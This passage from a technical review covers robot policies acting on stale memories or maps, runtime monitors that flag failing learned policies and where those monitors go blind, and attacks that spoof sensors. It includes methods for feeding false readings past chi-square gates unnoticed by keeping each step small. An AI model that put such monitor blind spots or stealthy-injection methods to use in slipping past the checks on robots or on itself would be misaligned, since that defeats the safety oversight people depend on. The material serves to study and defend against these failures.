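Jang and colleagues tested six policies with an empty instruction. All six moved the arm in every one of 200 trials, and five completed some task anyway, in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. The two versions of GR00T also started moving every time the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of those trials.

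One of the three remedies they tried was adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. This stopped none of the six policies, and it cut one of them, SmolVLA, from 75.5% to 1.0% success on valid tasks.

The second remedy resembles an innovation test. The software generates one action chunk for the given instruction and another for an empty one, and holds the arm still if the two hardly differ. It sets the threshold above 95% of the differences that the policy's random variation alone produces. For five policies, this kept the arm still at least 96% of the time when the instruction was "do something" or the nonsense word "xxx", and wrongly blocked at most 5% of valid instructions. It worked poorly for π0.5, where it let through 34% of the "xxx" trials and blocked 22% of valid instructions. Because the test checks only whether the words change the movement, an impossible request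 that changes it would pass.

The third was to retrain GR00T on examples in which the arm stayed still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. The retrained policies never completed a task when given such instructions, although the arm often drifted several centimetres. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, they started every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of trials, about as often as without the retraining. They had learned to recognise meaningless instructions, which doesn't require any information about the scene.

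### Written notes that have gone stale

Some robot controllers also store written notes, and Sun and Zhang tested what happens when such notes become false. Their grid world, SpatialSTALE, has 8 × 8 cells, each either safe ice or a deadly hole. A language model has to move from one corner to the opposite one within 50 steps. Its memory starts with a correct written entry for each of the 64 cells. The software then turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal.

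The changes follow one of three patterns.

- **Scattered:** 5 to 7 changes across the grid before the walk starts, which make about 9% of the entries stale.
- **Clustered:** 12 to 16 changes close together before the walk starts, which make about 14% stale.
- **Ongoing:** two cells at a time during the walk, which also make about 14% stale by the end.

The first task is to find the stale entries by comparing the notes with the current grid. The model receives the grid either as a text listing or as a simple coloured image with a coordinate printed in each cell. Six models each did this on 50 grids per pattern in both formats, for 1,800 runs in all. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of stale entries a model finds with the share of entries it flags that really are stale.

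With text, four of the models averaged above 0.88. With images of the same grids, their scores spread widely. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887, almost the same as with text, which shows that the images were readable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.13, GPT-4o lost 0.60, and GLM-5.1 fell to 0.067. (The other two, small versions of InternVL3, did poorly even with text.)

GLM-5.1's errors show how a stored note can override an observation. When the notes called a cell safe, the model marked the entry as stale about equally often whether the cell was safe (5.0%) or a hole (4.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 1.4% of safe cells and 92.5% of holes. In one case, GLM-5.1 wrote that the image "clearly shows" light blue ice where there was a dark hole. It reported full confidence in all 6,400 of its judgments, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have removed any errors.

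The second task is to walk across the grid. Four models did this with text listings, in 12,000 episodes in total. At every step, the model received the complete and correct current grid. The table shows how often each model died after clustered changes, depending on what happened to its notes.

| Model | No notes | All notes kept | One self-check of all notes | Audit in batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
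| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In the last two columns, the model itself judged which entries were stale, and the software removed them before the walk. For GPT-4o, checking all 64 entries at once worked much worse than checking ten at a time. In a separate test with scattered changes, its F1 fell from 0.94 when it judged entries one at a time to 0.91 in batches of ten and 0.88 in batches of twenty.

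Every model died more often when it kept all its notes than when it had none. When GPT-4o kept all its notes, its fatal walks lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, which is consistent with the model following its notes into a hole.

Sun and Zhang then replaced GPT-4o's judgments about which entries were stale with the correct answers. GPT-4o's success rate changed by no more than 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Better detection of stale notes would therefore have helped little, and most of the remaining failures must have come from how the model chose its steps. The results without notes support this, since GPT-4o died in 28% of those walks even though the listing included every hole. An ordinary route-finding program would have avoided them all.

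The numbers don't carry over to real robots. The grid is tiny, the changes are unambiguous, and several of the models are out of date, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and produced the most striking results. The comparison with having no notes is also unusually unfavorable to memory, because the model could see the whole grid and the notes added no information. A robot in a house can't discard its notes, because it needs them for the rooms it can't see.

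### Models that build their own maps

SpatialSTALE gives the model finished notes, while *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs can make a good map themselves. Eleven models each explored 16 simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools with four to six rooms. They had to record the objects they found and then choose the safest room for people to gather in during an evacuation.

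In one version of the test, a program stored the map and showed it to the model at every step. In the other, the model had only the record of its past images and answers. The table shows the share of objects the model had seen that appeared in the right room on its final map.

| Model | Program stores the map | Model must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 43% |
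| GPT-6 Sol | 64% | 59% |
| Seven open-weight models, average | 56% | 29% |

The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost 27 percentage points without the stored map. About 15 of those points came from objects they never recorded, and 12 from objects they recorded correctly but later dropped. With a stored map, between 15% and 69% of an open-weight model's entries were correct, compared with 90% for Gemini 4 Argon.

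La Malfa and colleagues also created a conflict between a room's name and its contents. After a model chose a room, they swapped that room's name with that of a different type of room and asked again. The objects, doors and current image stayed the same. The open-weight models switched to the room that now had the chosen name in 33% of cases, compared with 9% when the question was repeated without a swap. For the other three models, the figures were 22% and 5%. The effect was significant for seven of the eleven models, and only Gemini 4 Argon showed no effect.

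A model that resists a misleading name can still give inaccurate explanations. Gemini 4 Argon had the best maps, but when a program stored the map, 40% of the checkable claims in its explanations were wrong, the highest share among the eleven models.

The objects in these buildings never moved, so the test doesn't cover stale entries. *FINDINGDORY* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 60 types of task in homes where objects do move. A scripted robot first carries things from place to place, and the model then receives the full recording. The model might have to find a soft toy that the robot did not move the day before. This tests whether a model can keep track of changes it has a record of. If a person moves a cup while the robot is in another room, the robot has no such record and can learn of the change only by noticing that the cup is missing.

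### Are better models closing the gap?

Perception has improved. When Fei and colleagues changed the robot arm's starting posture in 2025, none of the ten models they tested succeeded much more than half the time. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a new world-action model succeeded 96.2% of the time on the same test. Qwen3.6-Plus found stale notes from images almost as well as from text, and Gemini 4 Argon kept an accurate map with or without outside help. La Malfa and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it low for Gemini 4 Argon, so these models might do better with more reasoning.

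Moved objects remain harder, and *ΔWAM* says its method does not by itself solve large rearrangements of a scene. The best results here came from changing what the policy learned or how it used the instruction, which suggests that general progress in vision won't be enough. π0.5 also failed to reach for moved objects that it had already located.

Memory could add to the problem. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a VLA a memory of earlier observations and reports 97.6% success on standard LIBERO. But only the robot moves objects during those tasks, so the score doesn't show how the policy would act if its memory became false.

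More skilled robot policies do not seem more likely to stop and question a task that has a false premise. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the three VLAs that did worst on valid tasks completed the original task in 23% to 60% of runs with a false premise, while the three that did best completed it in 69% to 77%.

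## How can a learned policy be given a check on itself?

A standard VLA has no equivalent of a navigation filter's innovation test, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the policy acts. Most monitors compute a score that should rise when something is going wrong, and they raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The designs differ mainly in the score, and many set the threshold by conformal calibration.

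### Setting the alarm from successful runs

A navigation filter takes its gate from the chi-square distribution. No formula gives the distribution of a neural network's score, so engineers measure it.

Suppose a robot has completed a task 199 times. The engineer notes the highest score in each run, sorts the 199 values and sets the alarm at the 190th smallest. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only from one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10/200, or 5%. With n runs and a permitted rate of α, the alarm goes at the k-th smallest score, where

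k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, 95% of 20 is 19, but setting the alarm threshold at the 19th smallest score allows false alarms in 2 of 21 runs, or 9.5%. The formula sets it at the 20th smallest score, which lowers the rate to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a monitor that represents a scene as a graph of objects, leaves out this correction and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

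Using the highest score makes the limit apply to a whole run instead of a single reading. Many monitors also vary the threshold over time, because a score may normally rise during a difficult step such as a grasp. The threshold at time t is the average score of successful runs at that time plus a margin, which comes from a similar ranking.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 199 runs the engineer might have collected. About one set in ten would produce a detector whose true false-alarm rate is above 7%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual detectors exceeded their target even though the average met it.

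The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A monitor that scored runs at random would also meet the 5% limit, but would catch only about 5% of failures.

The guarantee also applies only to runs of the same kind, which statisticians call exchangeable. If someone rearranges the kitchen, successful runs may score higher than before, and the guarantee no longer limits the false-alarm rate. Most conflicts between a robot's senses and its prior arise because something has changed, so the guarantee usually doesn't hold when a conflict occurs.

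### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

One kind of monitor scores how far the robot's current observations are from those in successful demonstrations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several such scores in a system called FAIL-Detect.

1. A network reduces the camera images to a list of features, and the software adds the robot's own state, such as the position of its gripper.
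2. A second network, which has learned from successful demonstrations, converts this list into numbers that follow a standard Gaussian distribution if the observation is familiar.
3. The score is the sum of the squares of those numbers.

This has the same form as the innovation test's d², but it measures distance from past experience instead of from a prediction. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds per step.

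Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would get 50%. The best-performing score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. The best detection times were, on average, shorter than a successful run.

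They also changed the conditions after calibration. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a run, and the old thresholds still worked well. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. Most of the scores did worse with the old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but a robot has no such runs when it first encounters a change.

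In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness when two simulated mobile robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but three monitors that measured similarity to familiar images flagged every run, including the successes.

This kind of monitor would probably react to a cupboard in the wrong place. It might react just as strongly to a new tablecloth, since it can't distinguish the features the robot relies on from the rest of the room. It can also miss failures that look familiar. FAIL-Detect's scores use only the two latest observations, so a robot that has stopped in an ordinary position may look normal.

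### Disagreement among sampled actions

Many policies start each plan from random numbers, so they can produce several different plans from the same image. Sentinel, an early monitor by Agia and colleagues, uses this variation to check such policies. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans partly cover the same moments. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and measures how much consecutive batches differ where they overlap. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a conformal threshold.

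The check should compare batches of plans, since comparing single plans would be misleading. If there is an obstacle ahead, a policy might reasonably plan to pass on the left one moment and on the right the next. A policy that is working properly should produce a similar mix of left and right in both batches.

In the box-closing task, this test caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes. With the unfamiliar boxes, the alarm came after about 15 seconds on average. The sampling can be slow. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans, and in their simulations the alarm usually came after a successful run would have finished.

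The test works poorly when a policy sticks to a wrong plan. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this type, it caught only 44% of them. A stale memory could easily cause such a failure. π0.5 usually reached for the place where an object had stood in training, and if it planned the same reach every time, its plans would agree perfectly.

### A second model that watches the video

Sentinel covers this gap with a vision-language model. It sends the model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and outputs "ok" or "failure". Because the output is a label instead of a score, there is no threshold to calibrate.

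The original version used GPT-4o for most tasks, and each answer took 14 seconds on average. Given a single image, the model classified every run in the box-closing task as a failure. Given video, it detected 77% of the failures and correctly classified 91% of the successes. The two parts of Sentinel together detected 93% of the failures in which the policy stuck to a wrong plan, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

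Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action disagreement | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

These samples are small, and the calibration used only ten runs, too few to support a false-alarm limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o.

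A check written as code can run without waiting for a model's answer. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Code-as-Monitor, in which a model turns the conditions for success into code. The code stops the robot if those conditions aren't met, without calling the model again. Code-as-Monitor misses failures that don't visibly move anything.

A model that analyzes video can also accept text, so an engineer could give it the robot's map or notes and ask whether the scene contradicts them. Sentinel uses its model only to check progress on the task, so it would report "failure" both for a robot that searches an empty cupboard because its notes are out of date and for a robot that can't open the cupboard.

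### Probes that read the policy's activations

A probe is a small network that reads the policy's internal activity and estimates whether the run will fail. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that uses activations from the last layer of a VLA before the model produces a movement. Training requires both successful and failed runs labeled by outcome, but the labels don't need to mark when a run went wrong. In one version, the probe gives each moment a value between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. An alarm goes off when the probe's score crosses a conformal threshold that varies over time. The probe takes less than a millisecond per step because the policy has already computed the activations.

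SAFE was compared with other monitors on tasks that were not in its training data. In simulation, it scored 78% on ROC-AUC, compared with 74% for the best alternative. ROC-AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 50%. SAFE was also tested on a real Franka arm, with 60 runs of each of 13 tasks, and some of its alarms came after the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper.

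The alarms become less reliable when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a Franka arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They then expanded the probe's training and calibration data with runs that included similar changes. The table shows F1 scores for detecting failures, averaged over nine alarm settings.

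| Policy | SAFE | SAFE with varied data | Flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The varied data improved the probe for both policies. But for π0, even the improved probe had a lower F1 score than a rule that labels every run a failure. Such a rule scores well on F1 when most runs fail, but a robot using it could never finish a task.

Another monitor of this kind tracks where the policy's attention falls in the image. *OGAM* (2026) reports that the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs, depending on the policy, and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The median stop came after 5 to 12 seconds, which saved 39% to 72% of the time the robot would have spent failing. In these tests, the scene stayed the same and only the wording of the instruction changed.

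But π0.5 often attended to a moved object while reaching toward the object's old location, so a monitor that checks only attention could miss the conflict.

A probe might do better, since the policy's activations seem to contain both the object's real position and the remembered one. But SAFE is trained only on the outcome of each run. A run is labelled "failed" whether the robot reaches for a cup that someone has moved or drops a cup that was in the right place. A probe could learn to distinguish these failures only if someone labelled their causes.

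### A world model that predicts the next observation

A world model is a network that predicts what the robot will observe after a given action, which makes it possible to calculate an innovation again. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a robot while it carries out a series of planned movements. The policy receives no new images during that time, so it can't react if an object slips.

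1. A separate network turns the latest camera image into a list of features.
2. The world model predicts the features of the next few images from this list and the planned movements.
3. When a new image arrives, the software measures the difference between the predicted and actual features. It subtracts the average difference for successful runs and divides by the standard deviation.
4. A further network looks for a lasting or growing pattern in these values and produces a risk score, because contact or a brief obstruction can cause a single large difference.
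5. If the risk passes a conformal threshold, the policy plans the remaining movements again.

The planned movements are essential to the prediction. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an object lying on a table is normal before a grasp but shows that the grasp failed if the robot has just tried to lift it.

Liu and colleagues compared several monitors on 12 simulated household tasks in which they disturbed the robot or its surroundings. They set each monitor to a target false-alarm rate of 5% and counted a failure as caught only if a new plan was ready while the robot could still recover.

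| Monitor | Failures caught in time | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| World model with the planned movements | 77.9% | 4.8% |
| Probe of the policy's features | 68.6% | 5.1% |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | 64.8% | 4.9% |
| World model without the movements | 48.6% | 5.3% |
| World model trained with shuffled movements | 37.9% | 5.1% |

The probe and the sampling test were at a disadvantage because they could run only when the policy made a new plan. Running them on every image would have required about 382 extra evaluations of the policy per run.

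The delay between a problem and the robot's response is short. In one illustration, an object slips 1.5 seconds into a 5-second plan. The monitor raises an alarm half a second later, and the new movements start 0.3 seconds after that. Without the monitor, the policy would not detect the slip until the plan ended.

In another test, without added disturbances, the policy's uncertainty was low but the world model predicted high risk in a quarter of the runs. These runs accounted for 48% of all failures. A monitor that relied only on the policy's uncertainty would have missed these failures.

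In Foresight, a second network estimates the chance of failure directly from the features a world model predicts, without measuring surprise. In simulated household tasks that averaged more than 8,500 steps, its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for SAFE. It also worked on real robot arms, but it didn't always transfer from one policy to another. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on runs of the policy π0.5 and tested it on another policy, ACT, its ROC-AUC was 0.94. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, its ROC-AUC was 0.56, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object and comes back for it later, which a detector trained on ACT may mistake for failure.

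### Is surprise a reliable signal?

A Kalman filter divides the innovation (the difference between the actual measurement and the predicted one) by its expected size, S. A video model's prediction error has no expected size to compare it with, so a large error may mean that something is wrong or only that the scene is hard to predict.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) measured the prediction error of the model V-JEPA2 on simulated videos of a falling ball. Below the ball was either a solid platform or a gap, and in each case the ball either stopped at that height or kept falling. Stopping was physically possible only with the platform there. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, with or without the platform, so by this measure a normal landing was more surprising than a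 fall through a solid platform.

They then set one alarm threshold on separate videos. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips, and its balanced accuracy was only 54%. In tests on other videos, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, while repeating a single frame raised it. But in three models that take actions as input, giving them the wrong action raised the error, which supports the way CheckVLA uses prediction error.

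CheckVLA and Foresight both build on an action-conditioned version of V-JEPA2. CheckVLA partly compensates for the weakness by scaling the error and looking for patterns over time. Without looking for these patterns, it caught 66.1% of failures in time instead of 77.9%.

A world model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared this uncertainty with the model's prediction error in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, using a real two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to handle cables in a data centre. Uncertainty classified 92% of runs correctly and prediction error 88%, but the difference could be due to chance because there were only 16 test runs, nine of them failures. Ward and colleagues warn that harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may cause false alarms.

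### Would these monitors notice a wrong map?

The surprise that CheckVLA measures can't reveal an old map error, because its predictions don't come from the map. Suppose someone moved a cupboard last week. The robot's first image already shows the cupboard in its new place, so the world model correctly predicts the second image from the first, and there is no surprise. CheckVLA restarts its predictions from each new image, which makes it better at catching slips, but it then compares each image only with a prediction made a moment earlier. Testing the map would require the world model to predict an image from the map and the robot's position before the camera captures it.

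*When to Trust Imagination* (2026) takes a related approach with a policy that predicts future images along with its movements. A verifier checks whether the rest of the prediction still fits the latest image. This prediction also starts from a recent observation.

None of the experiments above gave a robot a stored map, made part of it false, and then measured whether the monitor could distinguish the resulting conflict from an ordinary failure. Agia and colleagues came close when they placed objects outside the range of positions in the training data, but they measured only whether the monitor predicted failure.

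In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) use two conformal thresholds to sort inspection runs into successes, known failures and anomalies. They ran the system on a Spot robot that inspects gauges. It could classify a map conflict as a known failure if the training data included enough examples. Otherwise, it would group the conflict with other anomalies.

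Systems with written memories can record that a stored fact conflicts with new evidence. *SCOPER* (2026) describes a memory that labels each stored fact "current", "stale" or "contradicted". A language model judges what the evidence means, and fixed rules check that the evidence it cites exists. In *ContextFlow* (2026), the robot acts on a remembered cue only if live evidence supports it. Both systems need a model that can correctly compare the memory with the scene, and several models failed to do this from images in SpatialSTALE.

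### Comparing the map with depth readings

If the robot has a geometric map and a depth camera, it can test the map without a learned monitor. For each pixel, the software takes the camera's depth reading and subtracts the distance the map predicts.

Suppose the map puts a wall 4 m away. The standard deviations of the camera error and the position error are 4 cm and 3 cm, which combine to 5 cm. If someone has put a cupboard in front of the wall and the camera measures 3.4 m, the measurement differs from the map by 60 cm, or 12 standard deviations.

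The test can still raise false alarms. A camera with 640 × 480 pixels takes about 307,000 readings per image, and a 99% gate would reject about 3,000 of them even when nothing is wrong. The software should therefore look for a solid patch of disagreement that persists over several images. At 30 images a second, three images take a tenth of a second, but ruling out a person walking past takes longer. A heading error of 1 degree also shifts the expected view by 7 cm at a distance of 4 m, which can produce large false differences at the edges of objects.

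| | Learned monitor | Geometric check |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threshold | Past successful runs | Stated errors of the sensor and position |
| What an alarm indicates | The run may be failing | The map and the reading disagree at a certain place |
| Typical delay | A fraction of a second to many seconds | A few images |
| What it can miss | A wrong map that hasn't yet affected the run | A dropped object, or a change that leaves the shapes the same |

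The geometric check can find a map error before the robot acts on it and show which part of the map to question. But it doesn't show whether the error matters for the task, so it would flag a chair moved to an unused corner. It also would not detect a change that leaves the shape the same, such as the salad dressing being swapped for a similar bottle.

Running both checks would help identify the cause of an alarm. If only the learned monitor raises one, an ordinary failure such as a slip is more likely. If only the geometric check raises one, the map is probably wrong in a way that hasn't affected the task. If both raise one, the map error may be causing the failure, although a lost robot could produce the same pattern.

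## What can an attacker achieve by causing a conflict or hiding one?

An attacker can choose the timing, size and direction of an error to get past a robot's checks, whereas errors from faults and map changes aren't designed to. The usual method is spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false signal that looks valid. An attacker can also edit the map or put something misleading in front of a camera.

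An attacker may want the robot to accept a false reading, reject a true one, or stop. Even stopping the robot may be all that a thief or a business rival needs. For each aim, there is a simple rule for settling conflicts that the attacker can exploit.

| Fixed rule | Opening for an attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the sensor over the map | Spoof the sensor | The robot accepts a false reading |
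| Trust the map over the sensor | Tamper with the map | The robot rejects a true reading |
| Stop when they disagree | Cause any disagreement | The robot stops |

A more elaborate rule has the same problem. If an attacker can reproduce exactly the inputs that a real blockage would cause, the software has to respond as it would to a real blockage. Engineers can only make those inputs harder to fake or add evidence that the attacker can't manipulate.

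Deception also makes repeated readings less informative. For the delivery robot whose map gives a 2% chance of a blocked corridor, two independent "blocked" reports raised the probability to 99.5%. If someone fakes a blockage on 1% of trips and keeps it up, one report gives a probability of about 49% and two give 65%. Further reports don't raise it any higher, because the attacker can fake every reading the robot takes.

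### Small false steps that add up

A gate limits how far one false reading can move the estimate, but not how far many can move it in total, so an attacker can imitate a slow fault. In the drone example, the innovation has a variance of 5 m² per axis, the gain is 1/5, and the gate rejects 1% of good readings. If an attacker shifts every innovation by 1.4 m in the same direction, the rejection rate only doubles to 2%. Each reading moves the estimate by a fifth of the shift, or 28 cm, so at ten readings a second the estimate is off by 28 m after ten seconds.

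A test on the average of many innovations is more sensitive, but an attacker who knows about it can use a smaller shift. If the test averages 100 innovations, a shift of 14 cm has the same small effect on the alarm rate, and the estimate still moves 17 m in a minute.

An attacker can also continue the attack until the time-out ends and PX4 and ArduPilot reset to the satellite position. A longer time-out makes this harder, but a filter with a wrong estimate will then reject good data for longer.

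An attacker can inject false data without raising the alarm rate of a chi-square test. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes an attack that does this by rescaling the innovations and adding noise to them so that they keep their usual distribution.

### When false data can stay hidden

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, worked out when an attacker can destabilise a system without setting off its failure detector. They assumed a linear system with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter and a standard optimal controller. The attacker controls some of the sensors and designs the false readings to fool the detector. (One of their proofs contained an error, but the theorem itself is correct.)

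Roughly, the attack needs an error that doesn't fade by itself, and the attacker has to control every sensor that would reveal it. A drone's position error doesn't fade, because flying does nothing to correct the position estimate. If the satellite receiver is the only sensor that measures position, the attacker only has to control that receiver. A camera that recognises landmarks would reveal the error if the attacker didn't control it, because its readings would disagree more and more with the false position.

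The theorem concerns errors that can grow without limit, but a limited error can still be dangerous. *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, by Mo and Sinopoli, shows how to calculate the largest disturbance an attacker can cause without being detected.

One defence is to attach a message authentication code to each reading. The sensor calculates the code from the reading and a secret key, so an attacker on the robot's network can't alter the reading without invalidating the code. The codes take up space, though, and a basic message on a car's internal network carries only 64 bits of data.

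*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) showed that adding codes to occasional messages is enough to keep the error bounded, even if the attacker knows which ones. In three automotive case studies, control remained satisfactory with codes on fewer than 10% of messages.

The drone example shows why this works. If the attacker has moved the estimate 28 m off course, the next authentic reading differs from the prediction by 28 m and exposes the attack. To stay hidden, the attacker has to bring the error back below about 1.4 m before each authentic reading. If one reading in every ten is authentic, the error never exceeds about 2.5 m.

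The protection gained by occasionally authenticating sensor data depends on the estimator and the detector. Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, studied an estimator that looks for corrupted sensors in short batches of data. Over time, an attacker could make the estimation error grow without limit, even in some systems where errors normally fade. Occasional authentication prevented this for some types of detector.

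A code also only shows that nobody altered the reading after it left the sensor. A satellite receiver that picks up a false radio signal will attach a valid code to the wrong position.

### Fewer than half the sensors

An attacker may completely control some of a robot's sensors without the robot knowing which. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that the robot can then recover the true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of its sensors.

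As in voting, the honest sensors have to outnumber the false ones.

The exact condition also takes into account what each sensor can measure. Let z be the difference between two possible states, F the matrix that moves the state forward one step, and H the matrix that converts a state into readings. The robot can correct for q corrupted sensors over T steps if, for every z other than zero,

|supp(H z) ∪ supp(H F z) ∪ … ∪ supp(H Fᵀ⁻¹ z)| > 2q

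The superscript is the power T − 1. "Supp" means the set of sensors whose readings differ between the two states, and the bars count them. So more than 2q sensors must be able to distinguish any two states at some point during the T steps.

A robot might have five sensors: a satellite receiver, two wheel counters, and a lidar and a camera that are each matched to a map. The wheel counters measure only movement and would read the same from any starting point, so only the other three sensors can distinguish two positions. The robot can therefore tolerate one corrupted sensor, instead of the two it could tolerate if all five could distinguish positions. If the lidar and the camera use the same map, someone who tampers with it corrupts both, which is more than the robot can tolerate.

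Fawzi and colleagues assumed a known linear system without noise and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout and can make them report any values. In almost all such systems with p sensors, the robot can correct for at most p/2 − 1 (rounded up) corrupted sensors. Finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the data can take a very long time, so they also proposed a faster method that works under stricter conditions.

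Noise makes exact recovery impossible. Khazraei and Pajic cite earlier results showing that, when noise is bounded, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the noise as long as the attacker controls few enough sensors.

### Spoofing a car that also uses lidar

A driverless car usually combines satellite positions with inertial measurements and lidar scans matched to an HD map. Engineers widely expected the other sensors to protect it from satellite spoofing. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese driverless-car system. The software used a Kalman filter with a chi-square test and was normally accurate to about 5 cm.

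The researchers first searched for the most harmful sequence of false satellite positions in each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive. On a local street, an error of about 0.9 m would take the car off the road, and an error of 2.4 m would put it in the oncoming lane. In 76% of the stretches, no sequence produced even the smaller error. The first false position moved the estimate by at most 6 cm, and five lidar corrections arrived before the next false position.

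In 14% of the stretches, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 m. This mostly happened when the filter's estimate was uncertain and the lidar matching reported a large uncertainty. The filter then gave more weight to the satellite positions, which pulled the estimate away from the true position until the correct lidar positions failed the chi-square test.

Suppose the innovation has a standard deviation of 20 cm and a false satellite signal has pulled the car's position estimate 1 m off. A correct lidar position then scores (1 / 0.2)² = 25, well above the usual one-dimensional limit of 3.84. The filter discards it, so the lidar no longer corrects the error caused by the false signal.

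Shen and colleagues then designed an attack that waits for such a period before increasing the false offset. They tested it on six recorded drives and allowed up to two minutes per attempt. With the best settings for each drive, at least 97% of attempts to take the car off the road succeeded, as did at least 91.3% of attempts to put it in the wrong lane. With settings chosen in advance by a separate procedure, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%.

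These results came from recorded sensor data, not from cars on the road, and the attacker has to follow the car and track its position accurately. The results also date from 2020 and mainly concern one company's software. But other companies' software can have the same weakness, because any filter with a gate can keep rejecting an accurate sensor.

A check on lane position that doesn't use the filter would help. When the estimate drifts to the right, the car steers left to correct it and leaves the real lane. A camera that tracks the lane lines could detect this, but the systems Shen and colleagues describe relied on localisation to detect road departures and used perception only to find obstacles.

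### False terrain warnings in airliners

Interference with satellite navigation is now common in aviation. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024. A working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The figures measure different things because interference includes jamming, which drowns out the real signal, as well as spoofing, which replaces it with a false one.

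Spoofing can cause a false alarm in an airliner's terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If a false signal makes the aircraft appear to be next to a mountain, the system warns the crew to climb even though the map is correct and nothing is ahead. Pudhari News' *Aircraft Fake Signals Increasing* reports that "pull up" warnings have become frequent in airliner cockpits.

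An altitude check can rule out some of these warnings. At 35,000 feet, an aircraft is higher than any mountain, so a terrain warning there must be false if the barometric altitude is right. The check doesn't help during an approach, when there may be high ground nearby. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly, but it points down and can't detect a mountain ahead.

Repeated false warnings may also lead crews to distrust a true one. An attacker could exploit this to get a real warning ignored, although the same harm can occur unintentionally.

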